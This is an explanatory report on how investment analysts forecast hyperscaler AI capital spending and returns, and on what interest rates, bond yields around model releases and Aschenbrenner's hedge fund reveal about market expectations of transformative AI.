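Investment analysts quote the capital expenditure (capex) of the hyperscalers more often than any other spending figure. Hyperscalers are the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. The consensus estimate is the average of analysts' published forecasts.

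### How analysts build a forecast

The quickest method is to add up guidance, which is what companies say they plan to spend. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) does this for four hyperscalers and gets $720–740 billion for 2026. For 2027, the companies gave only phrases such as "increase significantly", so analysts have to estimate the amount themselves.

Another method starts with chip production. The research firm SemiAnalysis uses orders for silicon wafers, packaging and memory to estimate how many AI chips manufacturers could make. It tracks actual shipments separately and then reconciles the two. According to its *Accelerator & HBM Model*, shortages first appear as a gap between them. Multiplying shipments by price gives spending on chips. Orders are much less useful for forecasting 2030 because hardly anyone has placed orders for that year yet.

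Analysts can also use chip sales to estimate the cost of everything around the chips. In *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs analysis, Lee and Greenbaum (2026) start with Wall Street's forecasts of Nvidia's sales and assume that Nvidia receives 75% of all spending on AI computing. They put the cost of a chip and its share of the server at $80,500. Their other assumptions imply roughly $50,000 more per chip for new buildings and $8,000 for new power supply. If the sales forecasts are right, they calculate a total cost of $765 billion in 2026 and $7.6 trillion from 2026 to 2031. They don't try to forecast demand.

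To forecast returns, analysts also need the rental price of a chip, how many hours a year customers use it, what it costs to run and how long it lasts. SemiAnalysis sells a model that combines these into a net present value, which is the future cash flows, discounted for the time until they arrive, minus the cost of the investment.

### What a delay costs

Suppose a company pays $100 million for a data centre with 1,000 chips (all these numbers are invented). Each chip rents for $5 an hour and is rented 80% of the time, so the chips bring in $35 million a year. Running costs are $5 million a year, which leaves $30 million. The chips last six years from the day the company buys them, even if nobody rents them, and are worth nothing afterwards.

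At a discount rate of 10%, $30 million received a year from now is worth $27.3 million today, and the same amount received two years from now is worth $24.8 million. So the net present value depends heavily on when demand arrives.

| Demand arrives | Years of income | Income, valued today | Net present value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 6 | $131 million | +$31 million |
| After one year | 5 | $103 million | +$3 million |
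| After two years | 4 | $79 million | −$21 million |

A one-year delay removes about nine-tenths of the gain. An analyst could correctly forecast the size of demand and still recommend a project that loses money because demand arrived two years later than forecast.

Most of the loss comes from chips ageing while they sit idle. If they lasted six years from their first rental, the project would still be worth $8 million after a two-year delay. A company that learns of the delay before it pays can postpone the whole project, and waiting a year lowers its value only from $31 million to $28 million. Late demand is much more expensive for the owner than a late building permit, as long as the permit arrives before the chips do.

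Other inputs matter about as much as the date. Even with immediate demand, the project loses $5 million if the chips last four years instead of six, and $7 million if they are busy 60% of the time. But if a shortage let the data centre earn 30% more each year once demand arrived, it would make $2 million despite a two-year delay.

Analysts value a whole company in much the same way, by forecasting its sales, profit margins and investment and then discounting the cash that remains. For hyperscalers, most of that cash is in the future. Arete Research, a London firm, forecasts that capital spending will consume nearly all of their operating cash flow in 2026 (Saxena, 2026). Lenders are relying on the consensus forecast that this cash flow will grow from $600 billion to $2 trillion, according to *Hyperscaler Credit Rests on One Consensus Assumption*, a note from the investment firm Apollo.

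### Estimates of capex in 2026

In early 2025, analysts expected hyperscalers to spend a little over $310 billion in 2026. By August 2026 the estimate was almost $800 billion.

The early figure comes from Barton's *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle*, an undated note from the investment firm Coatue that appears to be from autumn 2025. It puts the consensus at about $518 billion, 65% more than at the start of the year, which implies about $314 billion then. The later consensus figures below come from Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) and *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026), and from *The macro implications of the AI investment boom*, a report for Apollo by Slok, van Steenis and colleagues (2026). Fitzgerald collected the guidance.

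| Date | Capex in 2026 | Type of figure | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | $314 billion | Consensus, calculated | Hyperscalers, not listed |
| September 2025 | $465 billion | Consensus | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle |
| December 2025 | $527 billion | Consensus | Hyperscalers, not listed |
| January 2026 | At least $640 billion | Guidance, with an estimate for Microsoft | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft |
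| July 2026 | $720–745 billion | Guidance | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft |
| August 2026 | $794 billion | Consensus | US hyperscalers, not listed |
| October 2026 | $892 billion | Consensus | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle |

Goldman Sachs also gives $465 billion as the consensus before third-quarter 2025 results, so it probably counts the same five companies as Slok and colleagues. The jump from $794 billion to $892 billion is harder to explain. The four largest companies' guidance fell slightly between July and October, so most of the jump probably comes from how each source defines capex, for example whether it includes leased equipment.

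Other totals for 2026 vary with which companies they include. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives $777 billion, while the research firm TrendForce gives $957 billion because it counts nine companies, four of them Chinese (Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). Someone who compared an early figure from one source with a later figure from another could easily mistake this difference in coverage for a revised forecast.

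Hyperscaler capex is also only a rough measure of investment in AI. It includes non-AI spending and spending outside the US, and it leaves out private companies and most of Asia. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, adjusts for this and estimates AI investment in 2026 at $1 trillion worldwide, including $581 billion in the US.

### Why the estimates were too low

Analysts repeatedly expected capex growth to slow, and it didn't. Goldman Sachs points out that the consensus at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied growth of about 20% that year, but capex grew by more than 50% in both years. By Vanguard's figures, hyperscalers spent $241 billion in 2024, so the early-2025 estimate of $314 billion for 2026 implied growth of about 14% a year. Capex actually grew by 73% in 2025 and, if the August estimate is right, by about 90% in 2026.

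The same thing happened a year later. In December 2025, analysts expected spending growth to fall from 75% to 25% by the end of 2026, but in the third quarter of 2026 Fitzgerald's four companies spent 84% more than a year earlier. Goldman Sachs had warned that the $527 billion consensus might be as much as $200 billion too low, but the shortfall was even larger.

Analysts' reliance on company guidance explains some of this. Hyperscalers raised their spending plans during the year, and analysts who had adopted the old plans had to raise their estimates too. Guidance also covers only the current year. Beyond that, analysts tend to assume a return to more normal growth, which is sensible for most companies. But after two years of large upward revisions, analysts should already have raised any estimate that nearly everyone expects to rise.

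Early forecasts also counted too narrow a market. Creative Strategies' *In 2023-2024 We Weren’t Bullish Enough* describes a March 2023 forecast that counted the 40 to 60 large models companies were likely to build and the chips those models would need. A June 2023 forecast put 2027 sales of AI computing chips at $125 billion. SemiAnalysis now expects about five times as much, even after a large cut.

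Some of the extra money pays for the same capacity at a higher price. Lee and Greenbaum estimate that an older cloud data centre costs about $10 million per megawatt and a new AI data centre $15–20 million.

Analysts still expect growth to slow. Vanguard's consensus for capex is $1.1 trillion in 2027 and roughly the same in each of the following three years. In July 2026 UBS forecast growth of 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028, according to Read's *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*. Past errors suggest these forecasts may be too low, but growth has to slow at some point. If capex grew by 70% a year from $794 billion, it would reach $3.9 trillion in 2029, or about 12% of today's US output.

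To judge when the slowdown will start, Goldman Sachs watches indicators such as imports of chip-making equipment into Taiwan and South Korea, memory prices and chip rental prices. In August 2026 all of them were near the top of their range since 2022. They give some warning about the next few quarters, but they can't show whether spending will keep growing in 2028.

### Will the spending pay?

Goldman Sachs has published both sides of this argument. In a June 2024 report titled *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?*, Jim Covello, the bank's head of equity research, asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve. He thought AI was too expensive for the simple work it could do, whereas the early internet had been a cheaper way of doing things from the start. He guessed investors might lose enthusiasm if important uses did not appear within 12 to 18 months.

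Important uses did appear in that time, mainly in programming, and AI companies' revenue beat most forecasts. Covello's doubts about the rest of the economy have proved more accurate. Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* puts the financial gain to other American companies at zero. That is probably a little too strong, since one in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported some effect on employment or productivity.

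Briggs has long been more optimistic than Covello. In August 2026 he forecast that AI investment would rise from 1.8% of US GDP in 2026 to 2.8% in 2028, and noted that spending on earlier general-purpose technologies had peaked at 2–5%. Slok and colleagues compare averages over each boom instead of peaks. They put AI investment at an average of 1.9% of GDP from 2022 to 2029, more than any other boom on their list except the railways (2.3%). Both comparisons show that an economy can afford to invest on this scale, but they are weak evidence about returns, because many investors in railways and telecoms lost their money.

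In 2024, David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia estimated how much revenue AI spending requires. He started with $150 billion of yearly Nvidia sales, doubled it to cover buildings, power and other costs, and doubled it again so that the companies using the chips could earn a 50% margin. The result was $600 billion, far more than AI companies were earning.

A good reply is that companies have several years to earn that money from the chips. If the chips last six years, one year's purchases need to bring in $100 billion a year. If companies keep buying the same amount, the required revenue rises by $100 billion each year, reaching $600 billion in the sixth. A large gap between spending and revenue is normal early in a boom, but revenue has to catch up.

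AI revenue still falls short of what Cahn's method requires. Spending on AI chips in 2026 is about $392 billion, so the method requires about $1.6 trillion in revenue over the chips' lives, or $260 billion a year, for that year's purchases alone. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion in July. Other companies also earn money from AI, but adding up everyone's revenue counts some of it twice, since AI companies pass much of theirs on to cloud providers. AI companies also pay cloud providers with money raised from investors, which counts as cloud revenue even if the AI companies' own customers have paid nothing.

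Goldman Sachs strategists reached a similar number in September 2026. They forecast that the five largest US hyperscalers would spend $1.2 trillion in 2027, and said those companies would need about $300 billion of AI revenue a year to break even (东方财富网's *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report). The revenue figure looks low. At a 10% discount rate, $300 billion a year for six years has a present value of $1.3 trillion, which would barely repay the spending of 2027 alone, and only if running costs were tiny. The buildings will last longer than six years, which improves the return.

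Current demand also looks weaker among the customers who use AI than in the market for rented chips. Growth in customers' spending on AI use has slowed, and Apollo's *Slowing Token Spend Shows Compute Demand Isn’t Unlimited* suggests that their demand may be unlimited only when computing is almost free. But CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out chips, says it is largely sold out through 2027, and Oracle renewed expiring contracts at prices 20% higher, according to Thoelcke (2026), *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*. This shortage is good evidence that AI companies want more computing now, but weaker evidence that their customers will eventually pay for it.

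### How long chips last

Companies spread the cost of a chip over its expected life, which they usually put at four to six years. A $50,000 chip adds $10,000 a year to expenses if the company assumes five years, and about $16,700 if it assumes three. Critics such as the investor Michael Burry accuse hyperscalers of overstating how long chips last, which makes their profits look higher than they are.

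The critics' main evidence is that Nvidia releases a much better chip every year. An old chip may still work, but once a new one does the same job for much less money and electricity, the old one may not be worth running. The company that owns the old chip would then have years of cost left on its books for equipment that earns nothing.

Lee and Greenbaum reply that companies can move older chips to less demanding work. They note that rental prices for Nvidia's A100 and H100, from two earlier generations, suggest useful lives of five to six years or more. CoreWeave's prices for those generations have since risen by 30–50% in a single quarter.

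So far the longer lives look about right, but those prices come from a period of extreme shortage, as Lee and Greenbaum acknowledge. If supply catches up, customers will probably abandon the oldest chips first. The companies have also bought far more chips in the past two years than in the years before, so a good record for the A100 covers only a small part of the money at stake.

Changing the useful life that a company assumes for its chips moves reported profit from one year to another, but doesn't change how much cash a data centre earns. How long the chips actually stay useful does matter to investors, as the earlier example showed, and nobody will know that for chips bought in 2026 until around 2030.

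### The autumn 2026 sell-off

AI shares fell sharply in late October 2026, after several large companies reported results. Alphabet fell 13%, its worst one-day fall ever, and Intel fell 29% the next day, according to Lang and Uberti (2026), in *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper*. Amazon reported lower revenue than analysts expected and much less free cash flow, the cash left after investment. Fitzgerald's four companies had combined free cash flow of $62 billion over the previous twelve months, down 70% from a year earlier.

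Some of this bad news came from the growth of AI rather than from weak demand for it. Alphabet's search advertising grew more slowly partly because its own AI was answering people's queries. Intel expected weak sales of personal computers because the AI boom had made memory expensive.

A larger fall followed on 5 November, when the main index of American chip shares lost 12.2% and the Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5%, according to 凤凰网's Chinese article *卖出AI硬件，已成为全球投资者共识* (2026). The fall came two days after midterm elections in which voters "overwhelmingly rejected data centers", according to Oreskovic's *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) also mentions worries about financing and returns, and cites a UBS estimate that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the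 US data centre capacity expected in 2028.

Share prices can fall this much without investors giving up on AI. At a discount rate of 10%, delaying all of a company's future profits by one year lowers its value by 9%, and a delay of about 16 months lowers it by 12%. But smaller expected profits or a higher discount rate would have the same effect, so we can't tell from share prices alone which of the three explains the fall.

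Some investors soon bought again. CoreWeave's shares gained 31% in the week to 12 November. The Chinese article describes Saxo Bank customers buying chip shares after the fall, and it rejects the view in its own title, which means "selling AI hardware has become the consensus of global investors".

### The first cuts to spending forecasts

Reports of cuts to AI spending forecasts in November varied a lot in quality. Thoelcke's article is introduced with the claim that Wall Street analysts are trimming the AI build-out, and it opens with a drop in forecast spending by 2030 from $7 trillion to $3–4 trillion. Those numbers come from a remark on CNBC by one investor, Stephanie Link of Hightower, who said "maybe" before the lower figure.

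A JPMorgan Private Bank report, summarised by 凤凰网, had firmer evidence of a change. Three hyperscalers spent less in the third quarter than analysts had expected, and analysts raised their forecasts for the next twelve months by the smallest amount since late 2023. Fitzgerald's four companies still spent a record $210 billion that quarter. Microsoft lowered its guidance for the year by $5 billion, but it did so because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

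The clearest cut came from SemiAnalysis on 13 November, only 11 days after its previous forecast. These are its figures for worldwide spending on AI chips, as given by 凤凰网 and by 456X Semi-AI (2026), in *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook*:

| Year | Old forecast | New forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $392 billion | $392 billion | Almost none |
| 2027 | $770 billion | $627 billion | −19% |
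| 2028 | $1,054 billion | $758 billion | −28% |
| 2029 | About $1,350 billion | $796 billion | −41% |
| 2030 | $1,531 billion | $923 billion | −40% |

Spending still more than doubles by 2030 in the new forecast, but barely grows in 2029. SemiAnalysis gave three reasons for the cut, which EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) also lists. AI companies had added revenue more slowly in the third quarter, investors had become less willing to finance data centres, and 5.8 gigawatts of US capacity would open late. The delayed capacity mattered least, although the elections had received much of the attention.

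The 40% cut reflects lower chip prices as well as lower demand for computing. For 2030, SemiAnalysis lowered the total area of chips by only 15% and the amount of memory by 12%, so most of that year's cut comes from cheaper chips. The cut for 2028 looks more like a real fall in volume, with memory down 30%.

Smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave face the largest cuts to forecast spending because they depend on borrowing. Bloomberg Intelligence lowered its forecast of their capex for 2027–2030 by 40%, from $1.27 trillion to $755 billion, according to 中财网's *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast for Microsoft by 11% and for Amazon by 2%.

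Even after these cuts, the consensus is still that AI capital spending will grow. Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us* reports a consensus forecast of about $1 trillion in 2026 and $2 trillion by 2030, with growth slowing sharply in 2027.

### Forecasting spending and forecasting returns

Anyone who said in early 2025 that the $314 billion spending estimate for 2026 was far too low was right. That forecast can more or less be judged now, but it is too early to judge forecasts that the spending will be profitable. In the earlier example, even the data centre with immediate demand takes until its fifth year to repay its cost at a 10% discount rate.

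Forecasts of spending and returns can also move in opposite directions. If chips wear out or become obsolete sooner, companies must replace them more often, which raises spending and lowers returns. If chips get cheaper, spending may fall while the buyers' returns improve. SemiAnalysis's new forecast cuts Nvidia's expected computing revenue in 2030 by 66%, which would be bad for Nvidia but could be good for a company that buys its chips that year.

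Chip makers and data centre owners also earn money at different times. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of data centre chip sales after production costs, even if the buyer never makes a profit. An investor who expected high spending and low returns could therefore have done well for several years by owning shares in chip makers.

Even then, the investor has to pay a sensible price. In 2025 Goldman Sachs's group of AI infrastructure shares returned 44% on average by mid-December, while analysts raised their forecasts of those companies' earnings by only 9%. Most of the gain came from investors paying more for each dollar of expected earnings. In October 2026 Alphabet reported record capital spending and told investors to expect significantly more in 2027, and its shares had their largest one-day fall ever.

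Over several years, however, spending depends on returns. The Bank for International Settlements, quoted in Where's Your Ed At's *The AI Industry Is Losing*, warns that disappointing returns could cause investors to withdraw financing suddenly and turn the boom into a long investment bust. An analyst can forecast next year's capex from guidance and orders, but a forecast for 2030 requires a view on when customers will pay enough to cover the cost. In November, for example, SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of chip purchases to a level it thought AI companies' revenue could support.

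## Where investment analysts and AI researchers differ on timing

Investment analysts and AI researchers forecast different events, from different evidence, and face different consequences when they are wrong. Their forecasts often look incompatible. In November 2026, for example, SemiAnalysis forecast that spending on AI chips would barely grow in 2029, while the AI Futures Project thought AI would probably take over AI research in 2027.

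| | Investment analysts | AI researchers who forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Usual event | A company's spending, sales or profits | An AI that can do a stated kind of work |
| Horizon | One or two years in detail | Months to several decades |
| Evidence they trust | Guidance, orders, chip rental prices | Benchmarks, time horizons, coding uplift |
| When others can check | Every quarter | Within months for benchmarks, not yet for AGI |
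| Cost of a date that is too early | Clients pay for chips that sit idle | Lost credibility, wasted precautions |
| Cost of a date that is too late | Clients miss the gains | Too little time to prepare |

These differences can make people with the same beliefs sound as if they disagree. Suppose an analyst and a safety researcher both think there is a 25% chance that AI automates AI research by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2033. The researcher warns people about 2028, because safeguards are useless if they come too late. The analyst leaves automated AI research out of a forecast for 2030, because it probably won't have happened by then.

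Incentives probably widen the gap. An analyst who makes the same mistake as everyone else is fairly safe, so analysts gain little by publishing a number far above the consensus. A researcher who predicts a striking date gets more attention than one who expects little to happen for twenty years. Both groups may also have money at stake, since banks earn fees from companies their analysts cover and many AI researchers own shares in their employers.

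### Flat spending from 2027 to 2030

The consensus forecast that Vanguard reported in August 2026 puts hyperscaler capex at $1.1 trillion in 2027, then alternates between $1.2 trillion and $1.1 trillion until 2030. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) similarly projects $1 trillion a year for five companies. Some researchers expect AI to automate coding and then AI research in those years, which would presumably make companies want far more computing.

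Even if annual spending stays flat, AI computing capacity can still grow a lot. If a dollar buys 35% more computing each year (an invented figure), the same budget buys about two and a half times as much in 2030 as in 2027. Spending over the four years totals $4.6 trillion. At the costs Lee and Greenbaum use, a gigawatt of AI data centres costs very roughly $50 billion, so that total would pay for about 90 gigawatts if all of it went on new capacity.

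The typical AI expert did not expect more than that. In a late 2025 LEAP survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast that large data centres would total 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. Even if only half of the capex went on new capacity, the total would be close to 92 gigawatts. Analysts mainly disagree with the minority of researchers who expect automated research this decade.

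It is also unclear whether analysts believe in the flat line. Fewer analysts publish estimates for distant years, which can distort the average. Suppose three analysts forecast $1.0 trillion for 2028 and two forecast $1.5 trillion, for an average of $1.2 trillion. All five expect 10% growth a year after that, but only the three with the lower forecast publish a figure for 2030, which is $1.21 trillion. The consensus looks flat between 2028 and 2030, although all five analysts expect growth.

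Vanguard's figures would fit this explanation. They dip in 2029 and recover in 2030, which would be an odd prediction, though rounding could also produce the dip. Apollo's consensus for 2030 is $2 trillion, so the estimates for that year depend on who compiles them and which companies they include. But UBS's forecast of 6% growth in 2028 and SemiAnalysis's forecast of a nearly flat 2029 were deliberate. Analysts seem to believe that growth will slow sharply, but the flat line is weak evidence of what they expect in 2030.

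They still disagree with those researchers about how automated research would affect spending. If chips could do a researcher's job, AI companies would pay much more for them, and $1.2 trillion would be too low unless shortages of power, factories or credit limited spending. An analyst who thinks this outcome has a 25% chance and would double spending should have an average forecast 25% above the central one. Most analysts publish only the central case. Researchers who expect the boom need to explain who would finance it, which analysts know more about.

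### What interest rates should do if AI is coming soon

Capex estimates run out in 2030, but investors also trade bonds that last 30 years or more. In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would already be high. Their argument has five premises:

1. Transformative AI would either make the economy grow far faster or, if its goals conflicted with ours, could kill everyone.
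2. People who expect to be much richer later, or dead, have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow.
3. When people save less and borrow more, real interest rates rise.
4. Bond prices reflect what investors know, because anyone who knows better can profit by trading.
5. Long-term real rates are low. The US 30-year rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, and in autumn 2021 Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4%.

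They conclude that either markets don't expect transformative AI in the next 30 to 50 years, or markets are wrong and investors can make a lot of money by betting on higher interest rates.

The second and third premises come from a standard equation called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, including for the chance that they die, and σ is how much they want to keep their consumption even over time. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Extinction risk raises ρ, so with 2% growth, a 5% annual chance of extinction would raise the interest rate from 3% to about 8%.

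Since nobody is certain about AI, Chow and colleagues also built a version with probabilities. The economy grows by 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives. There is then a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance of 30% growth. These are the effects of different beliefs on the 30-year real rate:

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
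| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | About 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The argument is much stronger against confidence in early dates than against a modest chance of them. With no prospect of transformative AI, the model predicts a rate of 2.8%, but the actual rate was 1.6%. That error is larger than the effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. The rate could therefore look the same whether investors took such a chance seriously or ignored it.

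The link between growth and interest rates has some support in the data. In the US, UK, Australia and Canada, higher rates on inflation-linked bonds have tended to come before faster growth. The academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), adds inflation forecasts from 89 countries and finds a similar link. But no country in the data was about to grow by 30% a year. The evidence on extinction is indirect, such as the finding that people in Malawi saved more when a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives.

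### Objections to the interest-rate argument

An investor who thinks rates are too low may be unable to hold the bet long enough. Chow and colleagues calculate that a fund betting against long-term bonds with triple leverage would return 162% if rates rose by three points. By the same arithmetic, it would lose 54% if rates first fell by one point. AI could also arrive so suddenly that investors have no time to collect their profits. Chow and colleagues reply that this requires an extremely fast takeoff, and that borrowing money to spend today makes sense even then. They also estimate that a three-point rise would be worth at least $1 trillion to people betting against US government bonds. A profit that large should attract patient investors, but few funds have clients who would wait ten years.

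Many other things affect long-term rates. In *Think Six Months Ahead*, Slok (2026) attributes high rates in 2026 to inflation and government deficits. Oxford Economics, which Ma quotes, thinks that a slower data centre build-out would relieve some of the upward pressure. If so, AI can raise rates through today's spending, whatever investors expect in 2040. Chow and colleagues reply that the effect of 30% growth would outweigh everything else. It would if investors were fairly sure of such growth, but a 10% chance of it by 2043 adds only half a percentage point. The 30-year rate rose by two points in 2022 alone, and Chow and colleagues think that rise was mostly for other reasons.

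Interest rates also depend on who gains from AI. In a model by Caleb Maresca, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). This can happen if the gains go to people who own AI companies, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to lose income. Chow and colleagues had already answered this kind of objection, arguing that the rich influence prices most and that 30% growth would have to benefit nearly everyone. The second argument seems weak, because owners could reinvest most of the extra output in more machines. But Maresca's result isn't general. In his earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), a race for AI wealth raises rates before AI arrives.

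Bond traders may not think about AGI. Chow and colleagues counter with examples of markets noticing obscure facts. After the US tested hydrogen bombs in 1954, shares in lithium producers rose 461%, although the government had not revealed that the bombs used lithium. But the bombs already used lithium, and a trader could profit from knowing this within months. Professionals underestimated capital spending on AI for at least two years in a row, so they may well be slow to price in something decades away.

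### Bond yields around model releases

If bond investors pay attention to AI, yields should move when they learn something new about it. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price, so yields fall when prices rise. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tested this using 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Andrews and Farboodi measured how US government bond yields changed from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after. Many of these periods overlapped, so they used a regression to separate the effects of each release. They compared the results with those from 5,000 sets of random dates in the same years.

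At some maturities, yields fell by an average of just over 0.1 percentage points and stayed lower for about six weeks. With a shorter window of 15 days either side, random dates gave a result this extreme only about 4% of the time, after adjusting for the number of bonds tested. With the longer window, they did so 13% of the time, which is much less convincing. The result does not depend on any single release, including GPT-4's, which came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.

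Andrews and Farboodi also checked whether Metaculus's median date for AGI moved earlier or later around each release. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier. Good news about AI progress therefore seems to lower yields, the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument implies.

In a simple model where people can insure each other against every risk, the average release would have lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome means extinction or an abundance so great that money stops mattering. Over 30 releases, that adds up to a fall of 1.5 points in growth or 2.9 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. It is hard to believe that three years of better AI convinced investors that growth would be 1.5 points lower. The first version of the study,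 *Pricing Transformative AI*, adopted this reading, but the July 2026 version treats it as one of several.

In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron argue that good AI news makes the US government a safer borrower, because tax revenue rises much more than public spending when growth rises. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would lower yields by about 0.7 points. At that rate, a 0.1-point fall in yields needs only about 0.015 points of extra growth, or 0.4 points over 30 releases, which is far more plausible. However, Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against a US default.

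The bond investment firm PIMCO adds that people who fear for their jobs may save more, which also lowers rates. Uncertainty plays almost no role in Andrews and Farboodi's simple model, but the model assumes workers can insure themselves against losing their jobs to AI, so it can't really test this explanation.

None of these interpretations explains why yields didn't rise around the 13 apparently disappointing releases. Those releases may not have been very disappointing, since Metaculus's probability of human-level AI by 2040 still rose by an average of 0.5 points around them, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17.

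### The evidence by late 2026

Two later studies also found that rates fell around AI releases. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, estimated the natural rate, the short-term real rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have passed. It has risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in three-day windows around AI releases. They used short windows because a lot of unrelated economic news can arrive in the longer ones that Andrews and Farboodi use. PIMCO found that a long-term real rate fell by a total of about one point on 43 release days since January 2023, although it rose by about one point over the whole period.

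These studies are not independent, because they cover many of the same releases. Andrews and Farboodi's data also end in December 2025, and Christensen and Rudebusch's in September, before the large advances of 2026. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) complicates the result. Andrews and Farboodi summarise it as finding that yields fall around releases of closed models but rise around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. That could fit the view that rates depend on who gains from AI, though the sample is small.

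Professional investors also disagree about which way AI would move interest rates. A Reuters column from May 2026 cites the Institute of International Finance and Barclays, which both expect successful AI to raise real rates. Slok expects it to lower rates. Until economists know which way good AI news should move yields, they can't work out a date for AGI from the level of interest rates. Low rates are still some evidence that investors don't confidently expect widely shared growth of 30% within a few years.

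Share prices are no easier to interpret. Chow and colleagues point out that faster growth could raise both future profits and the rate at which investors discount them, so share prices could rise or fall. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents wrote except for the preface, suggests that investors may buy AI shares as insurance against AI taking their income, in which case high prices wouldn't show optimism.

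### Aschenbrenner's fund

Some investors have bet directly on fast AI progress. The best known is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Sharon Goldman's *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (2025) describes how he used an essay on the future of AI to build a $1.5 billion hedge fund, Situational Awareness.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund bought shares in companies that supply memory, power and data centres, and bet against software companies that AI might replace, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *Boy Wonder Leopold Aschenbrenner Blows Up*. Betting against bonds was not its main strategy. The fund reportedly used leverage as high as 400%.

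Aschenbrenner's fund gained a reported 439% in the first half of 2026 and peaked at $45 billion, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. In July, AI shares fell and the fund's banks demanded more collateral. It sold most of its listed shares to Citadel, a larger hedge fund, just before the market recovered. Sen and Saini report that the fund's portfolio lost 67% of its value that month. If the fund held $4 of shares for every dollar of its investors' money, a 17% fall in those shares would be enough to cause that loss. Fortune reports that the trading firm Jane Street lost roughly $15 billion in July as the fund's troubles pushed down prices.

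The fund's results depended heavily on when someone invested. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* gives the third-quarter loss, while BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026) gives the gain for the year through September. Both figures are consistent with the reported first-half return. At that return, $100 invested in January would have grown to $539 by the end of June and then shrunk to about $189 by the end of September, while $100 invested at the end of June would have shrunk to $35. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter* (Beren, 2026) describes a fall in the positions the fund had to disclose, not an investment loss. Such filings leave out private holdings, including the stake in Anthropic that the fund kept.

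The gains in early 2026 are some evidence that the market had underestimated demand for computing, which fits the repeated increases in capex forecasts. The gains are weak evidence about when AI will automate research, because memory and power companies would also profit from AI that was merely popular. The July loss is weak evidence against early dates for the same reason. The fund also made one large, leveraged bet, and it is famous partly because its results were extreme.

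The fund's near-collapse is better evidence that investors who expect fast AI progress can't always move prices to the level they think is right. Aschenbrenner may have been right about demand and still had to sell at a bad time. He now describes his approach to risk as "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never."

Chow and colleagues' bet against long-term bonds would probably have made money since January 2023, at least before costs, because long-term real rates rose. But those rates fell around model releases and rose the rest of the time, so the gain probably didn't come from investors starting to expect transformative AI.

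## How to decide when the date is unknown

Companies and governments can't put off every decision until forecasters agree on a date. They don't always need to wait, because the best choice often depends less on the median forecast date than on how bad it would be to act too early or too late.

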